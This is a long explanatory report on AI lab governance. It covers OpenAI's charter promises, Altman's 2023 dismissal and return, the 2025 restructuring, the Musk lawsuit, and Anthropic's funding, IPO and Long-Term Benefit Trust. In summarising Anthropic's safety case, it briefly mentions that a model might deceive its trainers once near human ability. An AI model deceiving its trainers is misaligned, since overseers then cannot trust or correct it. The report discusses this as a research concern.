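OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, as it promised in 2019. But OpenAI dropped the cap on investors' profits in October 2025, and it has never acted on its 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI. The nonprofit's directors used their full power against management once, when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. In May 2026 the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit found that he had sued too late, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a legal promise.

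### What OpenAI promised, and who could enforce it

Some of OpenAI's early statements were too vague to break. These were definite enough to test:

| Commitment | Where OpenAI made it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Use its assets for a charitable purpose | Certificate of incorporation, 2015 | Its directors and the state attorneys general |
| Stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and help it | OpenAI Charter, 2018 | The nonprofit's directors |
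| Keep the nonprofit in control of the company | Partnership terms, 2019 | The nonprofit's directors and, indirectly, the attorneys general |
| Cap investors' returns | Agreements with investors, from 2019 | The nonprofit, which could also agree to drop the cap |

All of these commitments relied on the nonprofit's directors. Donors had little say. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, Delaware does not let donors sue to enforce the duties of a charity's directors. If the directors failed in those duties, enforcement was left mostly to the attorneys general, who have many other charities to watch.

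### The promise to step aside

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. The Charter declared that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a duty that humanity cannot enforce in court. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

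This was an unusual offer for a lab to make, and a sincere fear of an AI race explains it better than a wish for profit does. But the trigger is very hard to apply. Somebody has to estimate the rival's chance of success, and forecasts of AGI differ by decades. OpenAI would also judge whether the rival's values were good enough. The promise only applies if the other project is ahead, so a lab that believes it is leading never has to step aside. The rival also has to want the help, and when an OpenAI executive proposed a similar arrangement to Demis Hassabis in about 2019, he turned it down. An agreement between two leading labs to stop competing might also break competition law.

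By 2026 the trigger was no longer remote. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI, and in June the analyst Nate Elliott said that OpenAI seemed to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close. OpenAI kept competing with both labs. It could fairly reply that nobody had shown that either rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, but it could have said the same in almost any circumstances.

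In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise among the ways the lab had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles that omitted it (Euronews, 2026). Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Musk had used the same image against DeepMind in 2015. Sharing AGI with many developers and users is in tension with the Charter's remedy, which is to step aside and leave the last stage of development to one careful project. However, OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, and the Charter was still on its website, unchanged, after the new principles appeared.

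OpenAI's removal of safety from the mission statement in its tax filings is weaker evidence that its priorities changed. Willison (2026) compared the filings year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that, in the filing for 2024, OpenAI cut the statement from several sentences to one about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That sentence comes almost word for word from the Charter, in which OpenAI also promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe.

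### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors needed nobody's permission. The company's investors had no vote on the board, and the directors had no duty to make money for them. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later explained, "Our goal in firing Sam was to strengthen OpenAI", and said that the nonprofit's mission came first. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". The board's stated complaint about candour also mattered for its control of the company, since part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive.

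Within days, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed it. The board gave in, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Adam D'Angelo is the only one of them on the current board. Most of the new directors had held senior positions in government or the technology industry.

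The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody overruled them. They reversed the decision themselves because otherwise the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

The employees had a large financial interest in the outcome. Outside investors had been planning to buy some of their shares, but after Altman's dismissal some began to withdraw and considered valuing the shares at zero. The sale went ahead once Altman was back. It closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The employees also risked little by threatening to resign, because other labs were desperate to hire people like them.

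Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board either, but it supplied the computers. Altman had told an interviewer earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Microsoft's share price had fallen on news of the dismissal, so the company had reason to act quickly, and it played a central role in the talks that brought Altman back. Its offer of jobs also made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could expect to continue similar work on Microsoft's computers. DeepMind's founders had no such option when they considered leaving Google, because a new lab would have had to start without Google's chips.

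Money may not have been the employees' main motive. Many may have been loyal to Altman, angry that the board explained so little, or worried that their work would collapse. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes its own account as speculation. The board might have won if it had explained itself more fully and chosen a successor the staff respected. The episode is therefore stronger evidence of the employees' power than of their motives.

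### Why such structures weaken

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments over time. Their theory is about companies with many small shareholders. Suppose such a company refuses to burn coal, although coal would be cheaper. A bidder who plans to burn coal offers the shareholders a high price for their shares. Each shareholder might prefer a clean company but sells anyway, knowing that one small holding will not decide the result. Directors who expect such a bid will start burning coal themselves, to keep the share price high enough to deter the bidder. The usual protection is to take power from the shareholders and give it to a board that they cannot replace.

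OpenAI had such a board in 2023 and it did not help. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor who applied the theory to OpenAI that December, concluded that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", according to Board Agenda. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against ordinary shareholders, who posed little threat, and not against "superstakeholders", who were the real danger. These are employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whose labour or computers the company cannot do without. Ordinary shareholders who dislike a decision can only sell their shares, but OpenAI's staff and Microsoft could close the lab.

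A start-up can hardly avoid creating such people. It has little cash, so it pays scarce researchers and suppliers in shares, as OpenAI had tried to do with Y Combinator stock when it was a charity. The chapter considers paying staff more shares if the company meets safety targets. But safety is hard to measure, a board that no longer puts the mission first could set easy targets, and employees usually receive their shares within about three years, while the worst dangers might take much longer to appear. Another idea is to borrow from lenders who accept a low return and whose loans would turn into shares if the company abandoned its mission. The company could then pay staff in cash, but few lenders would accept such terms, and a frontier lab needs tens of billions of dollars. Two other law professors, Fan and Nguyen, want the law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board.

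Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure, in which people appointed to guard a mission do too much. They compare OpenAI to Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli manufacturer. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and permanently allowed the manufacturer to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. At OpenAI, the directors nearly wiped out the investors and then lost their seats. Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the most safety-minded researchers, eventually left to start rival labs.

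In both cases, the guardians lost because somebody else had more practical power. Two cases are limited evidence, and they fit amoral drift about as well as they fit Fried and Reiter's warning. But they do suggest that a power to overrule everybody else is much weaker in practice than on paper if its holders can use it only by wrecking the company.

### The restructuring of 2025

The dismissal set off OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a PBC and give the nonprofit a "significant" stake. The nonprofit would have lost its oversight of the company, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms. It would have become a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to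 the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, the campaign whose open letter had opposed the plan.

OpenAI could not safely go ahead if the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, or California, where it is based, went to court to protect the charity's assets. After more than a year of review Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California reached his own agreement with the lab. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general had secured these terms:

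- The Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors, and it keeps access to the company's research, intellectual property and other resources (Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*).
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the interests of shareholders.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product, and within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)).
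- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it accepts any limit on its powers. Its directors must report to the attorneys general twice a year, and the company's senior staff every quarter (*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*).

The attorneys general said they relied on these conditions and kept the right to go to court over them. This is the best evidence that a founding commitment bound OpenAI. Because the founders had chosen a charity in 2015, two public officials had the power to object ten years later. If they had formed an ordinary company, as Musk first suggested, OpenAI could probably have carried out its December 2024 plan with only its investors' approval.

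Whether the Foundation will use its powers is much less certain. OpenAI's *Our structure* names eight Foundation directors, including Altman. All except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, and one of those seven was due to leave it within a year. So if the Foundation ever overrules the company, most of its directors will be overruling a board they also sit on. OpenAI said it wanted the overlap to avoid "fragmented governance", but one body can't check another without some separation between them.

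Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory", arguing that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit did try in November 2023, but most of the directors responsible lost their seats. Fried and Reiter object that the Foundation still has enough legal power for the same crisis to happen again. They may be right about its legal power, but Weissman may also be right that it has little control in practice, since every later director knows what happened to the previous ones.

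### What the nonprofit gave up with the cap

The new company can pay its investors unlimited returns, and all shareholders now own the same kind of ordinary stock. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

Under the old terms, the other partners were to receive their capped profits first, more than $250 billion in total, and the nonprofit was to receive everything after that. Suppose the cap was exactly $250 billion and the Foundation's share stays at 26%. If the company pays out *V* over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received *V* minus $250 billion under the old terms and receives 0.26 × *V* under the new ones. The two amounts are equal when *V* is about $338 billion.

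| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Nonprofit's share, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new terms look better in a full comparison, because part of Microsoft's cap was rising by 20% a year and each new investor under the old structure would have added to the total investors could receive. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to further shares, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. But the Foundation's 26% stake shrinks whenever the company sells new shares.

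Under the new terms, the nonprofit does better if OpenAI becomes a successful ordinary business, and far worse if AGI makes OpenAI the most valuable company in history. The founders designed the profit cap for the second case. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profit in a company worth well over $500 billion. He compared the outcome to being mugged by someone who agrees to take only half of your money. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, instead stressed in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives".

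In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the cap, which was that limited returns would keep it from trying to "capture value without bound" and so risking the release of something catastrophically dangerous. Its deal with Microsoft a month earlier had already weakened that limit. If the argument was right, removing the cap altogether made OpenAI's incentives more dangerous. Removing it also changed the incentives of the Foundation, which can halt a risky product but now grows richer in proportion to the company's value.

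### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024. His claims at trial included breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had profited unfairly at the charity's expense. He asked the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts. He also sought money, though reports of the amount differ. Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* put it at more than $180 billion, while The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) gave $134 billion in its headline.

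Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that "you can't steal a charity". He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. The comparison is partly fair, because the nonprofit had moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property into the company. OpenAI's side replied that Musk had known of the plans all along, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Musk had asked for control of a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, and Altman had sent him the terms of the capped-profit company in 2018. This weakens Musk's claim that the others deceived him, but it is much weaker evidence that the conversion was proper, because a charity's assets do not belong to its donors and Musk could not have consented on the public's behalf.

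On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late (WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). He had three years to sue after learning of the conduct he complained about, and the jury found that he knew about it as early as 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims.

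OpenAI won the case, but nobody decided whether it had broken its founding promises. The verdict form covered only the time limit for suing, so the jurors never reached the question of charitable trust. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* quotes Molo's view that the evidence on that question was "quite strong in our favor".

The time limit for suing makes a gradual change especially hard to challenge. In 2019 OpenAI still had a profit cap, a Charter and a nonprofit in full control, so a lawsuit then might have looked premature. By the time the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the first steps in the change were years old.

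Musk announced on social media that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when he knew enough to sue was a question of fact, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. No appeals court had ruled by early December 2026.

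### The reply that the mission needed the capital

OpenAI defends all these changes by arguing that it could not pursue its mission without far more money than donors or capped investors would provide. Before the restructuring closed, Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that it would let the lab raise "the capital required to accomplish our mission". The history of the $1 billion pledge partly supports him, since gifts had brought in only about a hundredth of what Microsoft later invested. But Microsoft invested that money while the caps were in place. Later investors may well have refused to put in more unless OpenAI removed the caps, although that is better evidence of what they wanted than of what the mission required.

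Whether OpenAI's founding commitments bound it depends largely on what its mission was. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI. On that reading, it could have stayed smaller and kept its promises. But OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. If that is right, a lab that kept its cap and fell behind would also have failed. The founders included both passages without saying which should take priority.

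The Foundation's wealth is the most concrete evidence for the defence. Its initial stake was worth nearly a thousand times everything donors gave OpenAI between 2016 and 2020. Taylor announced that it would first commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means protecting society from the risks of AI much as the cybersecurity industry protects computer networks. Even 1% of this would be 25 times the $10 million that Musk gave for AI safety research in 2015. But Taylor set no date for spending the pledged money, and most of the money in OpenAI's first pledge never arrived. The $50 million People-First AI Fund, which the nonprofit set up before the restructuring, equals about 0.04% of the value of the initial stake. The Foundation's wealth is also mostly OpenAI stock, so its ability to give depends on the value of the company it is supposed to restrain.

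A stock market listing would bring in more capital and let shareholders sell easily. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed the first paperwork, a week after Anthropic disclosed a similar step, but said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In September Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", and *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported the delay. By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026)).

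A bidder like the coal-burning one Hart and Zingales describe could not easily take over a listed OpenAI, as long as the Foundation keeps its sole right to appoint the directors. Pressure from employees would be harder to resist, because they could see within minutes how much a decision to hold back a product had reduced the value of their shares.

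## Why was Anthropic founded, and who paid for it?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 because, by their own account, they did not trust its leaders to handle powerful AI well. Others who were there remember a fight over who would run research. People who worried about AI paid for most of the company's first two years, but their money is now a tiny part of what it has raised. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A trust with no financial stake in the company has the right to choose most of its directors.

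### The break with OpenAI

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. According to the announcement, he and a handful of colleagues planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Altman said he looked forward to collaborating with them. Amodei's sister Daniela, who had overseen safety and policy, left too, as did several of the people who had built GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had begun selling access to that June.

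Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that a group inside OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving as labs put more computing power into them, but that somebody also had to make them safe. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024 he denied that the group had left over the Microsoft deal or over selling products, pointing out that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. He said it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. In a 2025 interview he said more bluntly that the leaders of an AI company had to be sincere, and that anyone working for dishonest leaders was contributing to something bad.

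Reporters have found more anger than this suggests. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes fights over who could work on the GPT models, and a meeting at which Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him, which they denied. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an account in The New Yorker that drew on Dario Amodei's notes from the time. By their account, he had wanted the 2019 Microsoft deal to protect the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it, and then found a clause that would let Microsoft block a merger with such a rival. So the deal does seem to have mattered to him, although he may have minded Altman's handling of it more than the deal itself.

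Ilya Sutskever gave a less flattering account in October 2025, when Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath. He recalled that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these terms.

These accounts differ more over motive than over events. OpenAI's announcement describes a preference for research over products, Amodei describes a loss of trust, and Sutskever's testimony describes a failed bid for control. The last two are compatible. Amodei's terms show that he had tried to get more power at OpenAI before he decided that its direction couldn't be fixed. That doesn't show that his concern was a pretext, because someone who thinks that the character of a lab's leaders decides whether AI goes well will want to be one of those leaders.

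### What Amodei has said about the danger

In the 2011 call with Tallinn and Karnofsky, Amodei suggested that there might be no danger to avert. Five years later, he and several colleagues, including Chris Olah, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed ways learning systems could cause accidents. One example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its instructions don't forbid it. They focused on practical problems with existing techniques and set aside extreme scenarios.

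Amodei's best-known warnings came after he had a lab of his own:

- **May 2023:** He signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hassabis also signed.
- **July 2023:** He told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.
- **October 2023:** On the Logan Bartlett podcast, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at somewhere between 10% and 25%.
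- **September 2025:** At an Axios event, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".
- **January 2026:** In an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023.

Neither percentage is a forecast of extinction. The first covered deliberate misuse as well as machines that nobody controls, and "really badly" could mean almost anything, so they don't show whether his view changed in those two years. They are also weak evidence of why he founded Anthropic, because by 2023 a reputation for candour about risk was part of the company's appeal. The 2016 paper is better evidence of his motives, since he wrote it before he had a company to promote. But it points more to a long-standing interest in making AI reliable than to a fear for civilisation.

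Anthropic used milder language when it went public. In its filing with the US securities regulator, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic also cautioned that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Companies have a strong legal reason to list every danger in such a filing, because investors can sue over omissions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the labs, wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentioned existential risk too briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, so as to sound like a normal company. On the day of the listing, though, Amodei told the crowd at Nasdaq that there was a "gigantic difference"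 between AI built with little attention to safety and AI built by people obsessed with it, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

### The case for building frontier models

Anthropic explained why it builds powerful AI in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. It argued that AI may have a very large impact within about a decade, and that nobody knows how to train very capable systems to behave well reliably. It also argued that safety research has to be empirical, because some methods, such as having a model criticise its own answers, only work on large models, and some dangers, such as a model deceiving its trainers, may not appear until models are close to human ability. Researchers without access to such models would be guessing, so a lab that wants to do this research needs frontier models. These cost a great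 deal of money, which the lab can earn by selling them.

Anthropic conceded that this created a difficult trade-off, because research meant to make AI safer could also hasten the arrival of dangerous systems. It said that it generally did not publish work that would speed up AI capabilities, and that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The public release came in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT. Anthropic might have reached the market first, so the delay is some of the best evidence that it was then willing to give up a commercial advantage for safety, although nobody knew in 2022 how valuable that advantage would have been.

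The document leaves open how dangerous AI will be and describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are nearly enough, and the main risks are misuse and disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a lot of hard scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very powerful AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn everyone not to build it. This argument is more careful than the one Altman emailed to Musk in 2015, because it explains what a safety-minded lab would do with its models. Its weakest part is the pessimistic scenario. Anthropic would have to tell its investors, staff and customers that it should stop making its only product, and it would depend on its own researchers to recognise when to do so.

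The argument also depends on whether researchers could get the same access another way. A government could have required labs to let outsiders study their models, or the founders could have stayed at OpenAI, where they already had GPT-3. The founders ruled out staying because they distrusted OpenAI's leaders, which is why the quarrel of 2020 matters so much to the public case for Anthropic.

### The first $704 million

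In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier invested in DeepMind and donated to the Singularity Institute. The other investors it named were James McClave; Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation concerned with severe risks from new technology. Anthropic named no venture capital firms. Tallinn has said that he invests in AI companies partly to displace money from people who care less about safety. He also worried that another lab meant more organisations capable of building dangerous AI.

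The founders offered these investors research experience as well as caution. Anthropic listed GPT-3 and scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with size, data and computing power, among its team's previous work. Amodei said the goal was to make "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them in ways that benefit people, though the company would focus on research at first. The announcement does not mention catastrophe or extinction. Like OpenAI's founders in 2015, Anthropic's founders made a milder public case for their lab than some of their backers would have.

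The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and his companies provided about $500 million of it. Bankman-Fried was then one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and he counted AI among the main risks to humanity's future. FTX collapsed that November, and a year later a jury convicted him of stealing his customers' deposits.

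The stake went to FTX's creditors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts it at roughly 8% of the company and reports that institutional buyers paid $884 million for shares in 2024. That sale covered about two-thirds of the stake, and the estate sold the rest a few months later for about $450 million. The largest buyer in the first sale belonged to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. So within two years, shares bought by a man who said he wanted to protect humanity's future had passed to a sovereign wealth fund and other ordinary investors.

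### Cloud companies, funds and the stock market

By the spring of 2023, Anthropic was making a different case to investors, one that could appeal even to those who weren't worried about AI. In a pitch document obtained by TechCrunch, the company said it wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

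The table shows who led or supplied the main investments. It leaves out some smaller rounds.

| Date | Amount | Main investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | Not announced |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Not announced |
| May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital, a venture capital firm | Not announced |
| September 2023 to November 2024 | $8 billion promised, in stages | Amazon | Not announced |
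| October 2023 to January 2025 | About $3 billion promised | Google | Not announced |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed, a venture capital firm | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ, an investment firm | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the hedge fund Coatue | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Investment firms, cloud companies and chipmakers | $965 billion |
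| November 2026 | About $119 billion | Stock-market investors and seven technology companies | $1.5 trillion |

Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised before the listing, and the first two rounds made up half of one percent of that. Tallinn and Moskovitz could not have paid for frontier models even if they had wanted to, and OpenAI's founders had already concluded in 2017 that donors could not. Anthropic was never a charity, so it could sell shares from the start and avoided the trouble OpenAI later had converting one. But this also meant that no attorney general had charitable assets to protect when Anthropic's structure changed.

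Amodei accepted that the new money might come from people he disapproved of. In a message to staff that WIRED obtained in July 2025, he said Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, despite earlier worries about enriching authoritarian governments. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the round that September.

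Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The sale raised a record $81 billion. The banks then bought all the extra shares they were entitled to, bringing the total to 1.127 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale.

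Five of those seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so some of the money will go back to the companies that invested it. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year from the end of September 2026. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company, worth roughly $220 billion at the offering price, and Google owned 13.4%, worth roughly $200 billion. Google, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, also owns DeepMind.

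Amazon's and Google's shares carry no general vote, though Microsoft also had no vote at OpenAI in November 2023 and still helped bring Altman back. Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when the company can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used such rights to pressure Anthropic.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

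Shareholders normally elect the directors of a public benefit corporation, so investors who wanted more profit could simply vote for people who gave its public purpose little weight. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term good, and in 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to stop investors from emptying that purpose of meaning. The arrangement has four parts:

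1. Anthropic gave the trust a special class of stock, now a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this class of shares as the foundation of the design.
2. Whoever holds that stock can elect and remove certain directors. The number was to grow with time and with the money Anthropic raised, and reach a majority of the board within four years. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four directors out of seven.
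3. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. They now choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.
4. A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers or end them without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an untested design.

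The trustees have no say in daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If they thought Anthropic was about to release something dangerous, they could advise against it and could replace their four directors with people who would vote to stop it. They also receive advance notice of certain decisions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong user loops, suggests that the notice is meant to give them time to act through their directors.

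### The trust's record and its critics

TIME reported in May 2024 that the trust could choose one of Anthropic's five directors, and would be able to choose a second from July and a third from November. That month the trust appointed Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, and a year later it appointed the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board in February 2026. On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. This was before the deadline of September 2027, but about 17 months after the date TIME had given for the trust to gain the power to choose a majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston concluded that Anthropic had "kinda" kept its promise.

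The trust's majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to loops. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, including both Amodeis, and Dario Amodei could break a tie as chief executive. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time, so the vacancy doesn't show that Anthropic was obstructing them. But if they had seen themselves as the last defence against a reckless company, they would probably have filled the seat sooner.

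The trust has also changed in character. Its first members included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who left in 2024 for a US government post. In October 2026 its four members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant. Investors, governments and the public may well trust these people, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

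The oldest criticism is that shareholders could remove the trust's power. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked, because they could apparently overrule it and the company had not published the details. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter, who worry about guardians going too far, see this override as an advantage. Fortune (2026) reported their view that Anthropic is a better model than OpenAI, one difference being that a supermajority of its investors can terminate the trust. Whether the override is a flaw depends on whether investors or trustees are more likely to make a terrible mistake, and on how large the supermajority has to be, which outsiders could not check. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich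 mitbestimmt* (2026) still called the trust opaque and its terms undisclosed on 22 October 2026.

Anthropic anticipated such doubts when it announced the trust in 2023, calling it an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. It has since said in its filing that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", but it declined to comment to Reuters. Flexibility is a reasonable aim for a company that cannot foresee what AI will do, but a founding commitment is supposed to take that flexibility away.

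### The founders' extra votes

The listing reduced investors' power but increased the founders'. In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would get extra votes for the first time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirmed this in October and set out five classes of stock:

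| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
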